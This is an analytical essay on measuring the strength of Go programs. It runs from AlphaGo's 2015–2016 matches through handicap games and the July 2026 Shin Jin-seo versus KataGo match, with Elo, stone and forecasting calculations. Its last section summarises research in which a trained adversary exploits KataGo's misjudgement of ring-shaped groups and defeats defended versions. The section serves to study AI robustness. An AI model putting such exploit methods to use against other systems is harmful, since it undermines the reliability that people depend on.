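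AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). The match list on computer-go.info gives 48 GPUs, but the site's page of graphs gives 176, as does the AlphaGo paper.

AlphaGo won 80% of its ten games against Fan, who had a European rating of 2759. If that was its true chance of beating him, the European formula puts it at 2856, or 8.6 dan. Wedd's mapping would put it lower, at about 7.7 dan, because it counts Fan, like every 2p, as 6⅔ dan. If a typical 9p is 9 dan, AlphaGo was therefore between half a stone and one and a half stones weaker than a typical 9p. The line through the 9p games from 2009 to 2012 had projected an even game with a 9p in autumn 2015. By that projection, AlphaGo was roughly on time or about a year late.

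### AlphaGo's lead over other programs in stones

In a tournament Silver and colleagues ran at five seconds a move, AlphaGo, on a single machine, won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. It is hard to judge the size of the gap from such a one-sided score, so they also had AlphaGo give its opponents four handicap stones.

White kept the komi in these games because AlphaGo's value network could only account for a komi of 7.5 points, so four handicap stones were worth only three free moves. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the company's blog post on the match, describes them as four free moves. Using that figure would overstate the gap in strength by one stone.

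The table converts the Elo gap to stones at the paper's figure of 230 points per stone. The last column adds the value of AlphaGo's surplus wins, converted at the same rate, to the three free moves.

| Opponent | AlphaGo's lead in Elo points | In stones | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones | Gap from these games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 961 | 4.2 | 77% | 3.9 |
| Zen | 1,002 | 4.4 | 86% | 4.4 |
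| Pachi | 1,592 | 6.9 | 99% | 6.5 |

The two methods agree well. They would differ by about a stone for both Crazy Stone and Zen if a stone is worth 187 points, as Labelle calculated from the paper's ratings. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines and was 250 points stronger, so it led Zen by about five and a half stones.

A comparison through human opponents gives a smaller lead. In the same month as the Fan Hui match, Zen lost 3–1 in even games to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan with a European rating of 2547. The European formula then puts Zen at 2419 and AlphaGo 4.4 grades higher. Both matches had very few games, but games between programs may also exaggerate the gap. Reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen in 2017, Andy Okun relayed David Silver's warning that handicaps between programs may not convert directly to human ones. Professionals there suggested that this might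 be because programs play slackly when they are ahead. Overall, the evidence suggests a lead of about five stones, with an error of at least one stone.

The KGS ranks fit this. Crazy Stone and Zen had both reached 6 dan there, though yoyoma thought the tournament versions were probably closer to 5 dan, and that one could therefore argue AlphaGo was 9 dan.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, commented on AlphaGo's games against Fan for the British Go Association. Diamond reported that she thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it was ready for the top professionals.

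DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's strength at two seconds a move on different numbers of GPUs. Brundage projected its strength at about five minutes a move by assuming that more thinking time helps in the same way as more GPUs. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings. From 8 to 176 GPUs, each doubling had added about 56 Elo points, so seven would add about 400 to the distributed version's 3,140. Brundage's projection was about 3,500, close to Lee's rating, without counting any improvement to the program since October.

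AlphaGo won four of the five games, which took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 with two hours for each player plus overtime. If it had an 80% chance of winning each game, it would be rated about 240 points above Lee and 600 above its own October rating. At Ootakamoku's rate for professionals, that is a gain of nearly two stones in five months. But a program with a 34% chance of winning each game would win at least four games in 5% of such matches, so a result from such a short match doesn't prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player. This is one reason to say that programs passed the best human in May 2017, when a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

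### Was it a decade ahead of the trend?

On the day of the announcement Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called the Fan Hui result a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. He attributed this observation to the paper, but Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away. A result that was on the trend could still have surprised experts who were not following the trend.

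The evidence for that belief was also thin. Silver and colleagues cite three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two predate Monte Carlo tree search, and the third is the Wired article with Coulom's estimate. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question.

Bostrom called AlphaGo's underlying technology "very much continuous" with several years of earlier development, in an article excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). Diamond called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". These statements are compatible, since neural networks for choosing Go moves had been public for over a year, but nobody outside DeepMind had seen how well they worked with a value network.

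### How much did hardware explain?

Brundage disputed the idea of a sudden leap mainly because AlphaGo used far more computing power than its rivals. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on eight, both without GPUs. Brundage argued that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than either of them, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen.

| CPUs | GPUs | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
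|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

The figures support this only for a single GPU. The second GPU added 557 points, far more than any later doubling, probably because one processor could not keep up with both networks and 40 parallel searches. With two GPUs, AlphaGo already led Crazy Stone by three and a half stones. Going from one machine to the cluster that played Fan added 250 points, about a fifth of the final lead. Even these gains may be overestimated, because they come from self-play.

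DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on one machine without either network, using only simulated games. This version had a rating of 1,457, well below Crazy Stone and Zen. The networks, and the eight GPUs needed to run them, therefore accounted for over 1,400 points. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo still beat every other program when its search used the value network and no simulated games. Brundage wrongly describes this as beating them without tree search. The policy network alone, with no search, reached only 1,517.

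Running the older programs on a cluster would not have closed the gap with AlphaGo. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol history in the making* notes that doubling a Monte Carlo program's processing power did not significantly increase its strength. At the quarter of a grade per doubling that Pachi gained on KGS, moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to 1,202 would have added about 1.3 grades. At the same rate, a computer a thousand times as fast would have taken Zen from 5 dan to about 7.5 dan, short of the world-champion strength that the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) suggested it might reach with a few more orders of magnitude of processor time.

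Hardware also mattered in training, which the table doesn't show. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, which few independent Go programmers could have afforded. Brundage also points to the size of DeepMind's team, which had 15 to 20 people when Facebook had one or two working on DarkForest. Nobody has measured how many stones of strength these resources added.

### Zen and the other programs after AlphaGo

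Zen is a test of whether the method needed DeepMind's resources. Later in 2016 it played three even games against Cho Chikun and won one. It ran on a single computer with 44 cores and four GPUs, half as many GPUs as single-machine AlphaGo. With Cho at 9 dan, one win in three puts Zen at about 8.5 dan, close to AlphaGo's level against Fan Hui about a year earlier.

Cho had also played programs in March 2015, when he won at three stones and lost at four. Against the same opponent, programs therefore gained about two and a half stones in less than two years, after gaining almost nothing in the three years before. Programs made similar progress against European-level amateurs. Zen lost 3–1 to Dickhut, a 6 dan, in October 2015, and at the same event in 2016 it beat Lukas Krämer, also a 6 dan, 3–1.

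The trend in Chou Chun-Hsun's games against programs up to 2012 projected that they would play him evenly in spring 2016. In July 2016 he beat Zen when giving it two stones and lost when giving it three, so programs were still about two stones short. A year later he lost two even games to Zen and two more to the program CGI. The projection was therefore about a year too early for programs other than AlphaGo.

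This supports Brundage's view that a cluster was not essential and that neural networks were already making other programs stronger, but it doesn't show what would have happened without AlphaGo. DeepMind published its method in January 2016, and Zen had no value network in a game that August, so its programmers probably learned from the paper before the match with Cho. Zen also had a corporate sponsor, Dwango. The evidence from before publication is more modest: Zen was ranked 7 dan on KGS and DarkForest 5 dan.

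### What the slowdown changes

Short histories of computer Go often skip from Handtalk's eleven-stone games in 1997 to the defeat of Lee Sedol, and stress that programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion within six months. A critic of one such summary recently objected that it leaves out 2011 to 2015, when programs were around the level of the strongest amateurs. Including those years makes progress look more gradual.

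But the same years also make the last step look larger, if one measures it in years of earlier progress. Programs had hardly improved since 2012, so a forecaster who takes the recent rate as normal finds a very large jump. For a lead of five stones, the results are:

| Period used for the trend | Stones a year | Years of progress in five stones |
|---|---|---|
| 9p games, 2012 to March 2016 | 0.25 | 20 |
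| 1991 to the end of 2015 | 0.66 | 7.6 |
| 1991 to March 2012 | 0.79 | 6.3 |
| 9p games, 2009 to 2012 | 0.97 | 5.2 |
| All professional games, 2008 to 2012 | 1.39 | 3.6 |

Yudkowsky's figure of at least a decade holds only if programs had been improving by half a stone a year or less. Only the first row shows a rate that low, and it is based on one win at three stones. At the rates for the longer periods, the jump equals six to eight years of progress, which is still large for a single program.

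AlphaGo was ahead of other programs, but whether it arrived early depends on which years are used to fit the trend. Lines fitted to data up to 2012 projected an even game with a 9p between autumn 2014 and autumn 2015, so by that measure AlphaGo was not early. In effect, it made up the progress that programs had failed to make during the stall. A line fitted to the whole period from 1991 to the end of 2015 would have projected 9 dan in 2021, which would make the win over Lee five years early.

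The dispute therefore depends mostly on how one interprets the stall. If Monte Carlo programs had reached a limit and nothing else was in sight, the flat line was the right baseline and the jump amounted to well over a decade of progress. If new methods tend to arrive every several years, as Monte Carlo tree search had in 2006, the long-run average is the better baseline. The long record supports the second interpretation, though it contains only two such changes of method. The jump also looked sudden partly because AlphaGo's earlier, weaker versions never played in public. If DeepMind had entered them on KGS during 2015, the record would probably show a steep climb over some months instead of a single step.

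### The width of the human range

Grace estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, but the starting date, some time before 1987, is the weak point in this estimate. In his history of Go programs, Diamond describes one from 1968 that could just beat a beginner and puts another, which he wrote in the early 1970s, at 20 to 25 kyu. If those count as beginner level, the progress took more than 40 years. According to computer-go.info, however, the early programs were so weak that even beginners beat them easily.

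Thirty years suggests a wide range of human skill, but other evidence suggests a narrow one. Brundage noted that hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and suggested that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. The two views differ partly because they are based on different units and different parts of the human range. The table divides the distance from 30 kyu to a champion at 10 dan into three steps, with Elo points calculated from the European formula. The dates are based on Zen's KGS ranks and, for the last step, the Lee Sedol match.

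| Part of the range | When programs crossed it | Grades | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 1 dan | Before 1987 to 2009 | 30 | 1,523 |
| 1 dan to 6 dan | 2009 to 2012 | 5 | 655 |
| 6 dan to 10 dan | 2012 to 2016 | 4 | 1,030 |

The last part of the range is about a tenth of the whole in stones but almost a third in Elo points, because each stone near the top is worth far more points. The share also depends on the rating formula. With the KGS constants, which give kyu grades more weight, the Elo share falls to about 14%.

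The size of AlphaGo's lead over Zen in October 2015 also depends on the scale. Based on ratings from their games against people, AlphaGo led by 4.4 grades, or 11% of the human range in grades, and by 834 Elo points, or 26% of the human range in Elo. A chart in Elo points therefore makes the jump look more than twice as large as a chart in stones does.

The band Brundage had in mind lies almost entirely within the last row. AlphaGo gained 987 points in going from one GPU to 280, which is about the gap between a 6 dan and the champion by the European formula. The range from 6 dan to champion is small in stones, and programs crossed it in four or five years, but most Go players are below it. Programs took more than 20 years to climb the 30 grades from beginner to 1 dan.

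## Using handicaps to measure programs stronger than the best people

Once programs had passed the best people, games without a handicap could no longer show how much stronger the programs were. Around the start of 2017, AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against professionals and won them all. A professional with a 5% chance in each game would lose 60 in a row about once in 20 attempts, so AlphaGo's lead was probably at least 500 Elo points, but the results set no useful upper limit on it.

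Playing more games is a slow way to measure a large Elo gap. When one player has a 1% chance of winning, it takes about 25 games to learn as much about the gap as from one game between equal players. Handicap stones solve this problem as they did for weak programs, except that the program now takes White and gives the stones.

### Handicap games from 2017 to early 2026

In May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, DeepMind announced that this version was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. The figure came from comparing two programs, so David Silver's warning about such handicaps applied to it. If the figure also held for people, a professional as strong as the 2016 version would have needed a three-stone handicap against the new one. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match, so nobody could test this directly.

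Other programs soon gave stones to top professionals. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played a farewell match against NHN's program HanDol. Lee won the first game with two stones after HanDol made a tactical blunder, then lost an even game and another two-stone game. White kept a komi of 7.5 points in the handicap games, so Lee's two stones were worth only one free move. One win in two games at that handicap suggests a gap of about one stone, but a result from only two games is compatible with almost any gap.

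Casual games provide a much larger sample. Nate Morse told Lantz that Fine Art gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the server Fox, and wins about 90% of these games, or slightly fewer against the very best players. At Ootakamoku's rate for professionals, 312 Elo points a stone, a 90% score corresponds to an advantage of 1.2 stones. The two-stone handicap is worth another one and a half moves, which puts Fine Art about 2.7 stones above an average professional. But the players have only a minute a move and little reason to try their hardest.

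A test event in April 2026 used even shorter time limits and larger handicaps. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, tallied seven games between professionals and an AI program. The professionals had five minutes each, followed by three periods of 30 seconds, and the organisers changed the handicap after each game. The professionals lost the only three-stone game on time and won the only four-stone game. They won one of three games at five stones and both games at six. Overall, they won four of the seven games at an average handicap of nearly five stones, which suggests a gap of about four stones. xela had expected the event to start at three or four stones, based on games between the professional Nakane and KataGo in 2024.

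These estimates range from one stone to four. The professionals' strength, the programs, the time limits and the players' incentives all varied, so the results can't show whether programs were still widening their lead over people.

### The match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

The July 2026 match, played over three games in Seoul, was a more serious test. It used a two-stone handicap, with half a point of komi for KataGo. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists the hardware as four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, but the site generated this item automatically, so the detail is uncertain.

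Shin won 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a Genesis G90 car, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Morse knew of no earlier handicap match between a top professional and a strong program with serious prize money.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points Shin gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | More than 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
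| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

The last column subtracts Shin's winning margin from his starting lead of 18.5 points. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) gives the length of the first game, and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) gives the length of the third. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) counts 290 moves in the second game instead of 299.

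KataGo opened the first game with a strange, distant approach to a corner. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him rather than simply the best ones, and he played too defensively. He then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

In the second game, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He chose the "flying knife", one of the longest joseki (standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out in advance). Some of its variations run to about 50 moves and fill roughly a quarter of the board. If both sides play it correctly, neither gains much, so Shin could use up that space and keep most of his lead.

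According to Morse, this worked because KataGo has no stored list of joseki and no information about what its opponent has memorised. Its search treated the sequence as a complicated fight in which mistakes were likely, but Shin had learned the correct replies from KataGo itself, so he could play that part of the game at close to KataGo's level. KataGo fought back later, and Shin told 羊城晚报 that he thought at one point that he would lose.

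The third game had no large fight. Morse thought Shin deliberately gave up a little of his lead at a time to simplify the position. Morse also thought that, throughout the match, Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo but was much worse at judging which of two promising positions was better. A simpler position requires fewer of these judgements.

### What two wins in three games support

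Shin's 2–1 win gives only a rough estimate of his chance of winning a game at two stones. The exact 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%. At 9%, he would win at least two of three games about 2.5% of the time, and at 99%, he would lose at least one about 2.5% of the time.

The next table converts this range into a gap between Shin and KataGo. It treats the handicap as one and a half moves, worth 468 Elo points at Ootakamoku's rate for professionals.

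| Shin's chance at two stones | KataGo's lead in Elo points | In stones |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (lower limit) | 860 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 470 | 1.5 |
| 67% (two wins in three) | 350 | 1.1 |
| 99% (upper limit) | −360 | −1.2 |

A negative lead would mean that Shin was the stronger player, which nobody seems to believe. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned blog post, quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible. The match is more informative about large gaps. If Shin needed three stones for an even contest, he would have had a 14% chance of winning each two-stone game and about a 5% chance of winning the match. If he needed four, his chance of winning the match would have been about one in 500. A gap of three and a half stones is therefore very unlikely under the conditions in Seoul.

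The points in the first table give a similar estimate. Shin gave up 14 points in one game, 7 in another and more than 18.5 in the third, for an average of at least 13, or one stone. Live in the Future does much the same subtraction and concludes that the gap depends on Shin's style of play, because he did better when he avoided fights. That is plausible, but three games are too few to separate the effect of style from luck.

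The points Shin lost can overstate or understate the gap in strength between him and the program. He gave some of them up on purpose to make the game safer. But in an even game he would have no lead to protect and could not keep simplifying the position. Losing only seven points in the third game therefore doesn't mean he would have come close to winning without the handicap, and Morse doubted that he would.

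The interval calculation also assumes that Shin had the same chance of winning each game, although he changed his approach after the first and may have learned from it, as MoGo's opponents seemed to in 2009. Counting only his two wins raises the lower limit from 9% to 16%, but leaving out the first game after seeing the result would bias the estimate in his favour.

KataGo's own evaluation cannot replace more games. 信報 gives Shin's chance at the start of the third game as 99%. Such an evaluation assumes that KataGo is playing both sides, so it measures how safe an 18.5-point lead is against an opponent no stronger than the player who holds it. Professionals who start with the same lead against Fine Art win about 10% of the time.

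### How the match conditions affected the gap

KataGo had much less time than Shin. The second game took 4 hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo made about 150 of the 299 moves. At 20 seconds per move, it used at most 50 minutes, which left Shin about four hours. Estimates of how many positions KataGo could examine in 20 seconds range from about 28,000 to more than 100,000. Go players disagreed about whether a longer search would have made much difference.

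If KataGo had kept calculating during Shin's turns, it would have had up to 5.8 times as much computing time, or about two and a half doublings. Each doubling added 56 Elo points on AlphaGo's cluster, and at that rate the extra time would add 140 points, or a little under half a stone. At the 200 points per doubling reported for ELF OpenGo, it would add 500 points, or 1.6 stones. Both rates come from games between programs and probably overstate the benefit against a person. Some of the extra search would also go to moves that Shin didn't play.

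A shorter time limit would probably have widened the gap for Shin too, since short limits hurt people more than programs. The effect of time limits may explain much of the difference between his result and the casual games on Fox. If his chance of winning each game at two stones had been 10%, as it is for an average professional against Fine Art, he would have had only a 3% chance of winning at least two of three games.

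The organisers also switched off KataGo's handicap mode, according to Morse. In some of KataGo's training games, one copy runs more simulated games per move than the other, and the weaker copy gets a head start. KataGo learns from these games which moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. With the mode on, it plays as if it had the larger search and so takes risks it would avoid against an equal. Morse thought the mode might have been enough for KataGo to win the second game.

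Live in the Future reports that Shin made a similar observation, calling KataGo "too perfect" because it did not try unlikely gambits when it was behind. A program that always chooses the best move against a perfect reply gives a person who is ahead few chances to make mistakes. Because KataGo tries to gain points, it avoids the careless play of the Monte Carlo programs in hopeless positions, but trying to gain points is different from setting traps.

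Training a program specifically for handicap games can make it much better at them, as chess shows. Grandmasters used to beat even the strongest standard chess programs fairly easily when the program started without a knight. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play at a disadvantage now beat many grandmasters at the same odds. Nobody had done comparable work for Go at the time of the match. A version of KataGo trained to give stones might therefore need to give Shin more of them to make the contest even, although it would be no stronger in games without a handicap.

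The sponsors told Go players that they intend to hold the match every year and adjust the conditions. One plan for 2027 is to keep two stones but turn on both the handicap mode and thinking during the opponent's turns. If Shin wins again, a later match could reduce his handicap to playing first without komi. The sponsors could measure how much each condition is worth by changing one at a time, as long as the same person keeps playing, but turning on both settings at once would mix their effects.

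### Why program ratings predicted a larger gap

The result surprised many people who follow AI, because program ratings seemed to put KataGo much further ahead. DeepMind's 2017 paper rated AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, at 5,185 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the older version. In 2020 David Wu thought KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo has improved since. A rating comparison cited after the match put Shin about level with the AlphaGo that beat Lee.

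These claims imply that KataGo leads Shin by at least 1,446 Elo points. If two stones are worth 468 points, Shin would still be 978 points behind after receiving them. He would win about one game in 280, and his chance of winning at least two games out of three would be one in 26,000. At least one step in this reasoning must therefore be wrong.

The chain of reasoning is off by about three stones, and Shin's lead over other players explains little of that. He may be stronger than the comparison suggests, but his lead of about 120 Elo points over the next-best player, which gives him a 67% chance against that player, is worth only 0.4 stones. KataGo was also weaker in Seoul than it could have been, because of its time limit and settings. Its search was still large by the standards of ordinary use, and with generous allowances these limits might account for about one stone.

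The conversion from Elo points to stones is a more likely source of the error. When strong programs play each other, the final margin varies little, so a small average advantage in points wins most of the games. If one program is three points better than another on average, and the margin has a standard deviation of two points, the better program wins 93% of the games, a lead of 458 Elo points. Against professionals, the same improvement adds about three points to the program's average margin. If that margin has a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier example of professional games, three points are worth only 70 Elo points, or less than a quarter of a stone.

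The Elo value of a stone therefore depends on which players' results are used. DeepMind rated the AlphaGo that beat Ke at 4,858, which was 1,119 points above the one that beat Lee. If the difference was three stones, each stone was worth 373 points between those programs. Shin's match suggests a gap of about one stone, so a 1,446-point lead over him would make a stone worth roughly 1,300 points. It is much more likely that the lead over Shin is smaller than 1,446 points.

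Differences in style also inflate the gaps. A program trained against its older versions can learn to exploit their particular mistakes, which raises its rating more than its strength against people. The error accumulates in ratings that add up many such steps. This problem is separate from the rating drift on CGOS.

An estimate made for the match, without these long chains, put KataGo's lead over Shin at 400 to 600 Elo points. That is 1.3 to 1.9 stones at the professional rate, and gives Shin a 32% to 60% chance of winning with two stones. His result is well within this range. But the estimate also gives him a 3% to 9% chance in an even game, which Morse and most professionals would consider too high. An Elo figure that predicts handicap games well may not predict even games.

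The stone scale may not extend much above KataGo. Morse thinks KataGo is less than one stone (about 14 points) from perfect play, and that a perfect player might gain only seven or eight points from it in a whole game. If that is right, KataGo's successors could gain thousands of Elo points against each other while the handicap they can give Shin grows by no more than one stone. Adding this stone to the gap from the July match puts Shin a little over two stones from perfect play, slightly closer than the traditional estimate of three or four.

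Morse's argument relies mainly on games between copies of KataGo, in which each side gains at most a small fraction of a point at a time. Such games reveal only the mistakes that one copy makes and the other recognises. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, the game looks nearly perfect regardless of what the correct result is.

### Why a superhuman program can lose to a weak player

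Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found positions of this kind in work published in 2022 and 2023. They trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played millions of games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, whereas a normal Go program trains against copies of itself and has to become good at the whole game. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions where those replies were bad.

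The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman. It steered the game towards a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo misjudged the group's safety and continued to evaluate the game as nearly won until it was too late to save the group. The adversary was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. The attack also worked against other strong programs that the adversary had not trained against.

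Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur one grade below the top amateur rank, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. This result rules out the explanation that the adversary won only by calculating KataGo's exact replies, since a person with a rough understanding of the flaw could exploit it reliably.

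KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training KataGo repeatedly against new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. The defences helped against the existing attack, but the researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. These won 91% of games against the version with the added positions, 81% against the one trained repeatedly against adversaries, and 78% against the one with the new network. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

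Morse believes the best-known attacks no longer work against the current KataGo, and that many other weaknesses probably remain but are harder for people to understand. Shin's plan in July exploited KataGo's style by avoiding complications, but it was not such an attack. He still had to play more than 100 good moves in each game, and KataGo did not badly misjudge a large group.

KataGo can give stones to professionals and still lose to an amateur because the two contests test it on different positions. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, so it evaluates the positions that arise in those games extremely well. Professionals who play normally reach similar positions, and a handicap match measures the average quality of both sides' moves there. An amateur trying to exploit KataGo looks for a rare position that it misjudges and accepts losses elsewhere to reach it. If KataGo then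 loses a group of 50 stones, the score changes by about 100 points, which is more than seven handicap stones are worth.

Any single scale will contradict at least one of these results. KataGo is stronger than professionals, who are stronger than the amateurs who beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo. Giving KataGo a grade raises the same problem. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games would put KataGo at about 4 dan, if he is a 6 dan and the KGS constant for dan players applies. Shin's match would put it at about 11 dan, with Shin at 10. The seven-grade difference is not due to luck or the choice of rating formula.

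Handtalk's results in the 1990s depended even more on whether its opponents knew its weaknesses, but finding a weakness now takes much more work. A forecaster should therefore record a program's win rate against a newly trained adversary and how much computing the attack used, alongside the handicap the program can give to professionals.
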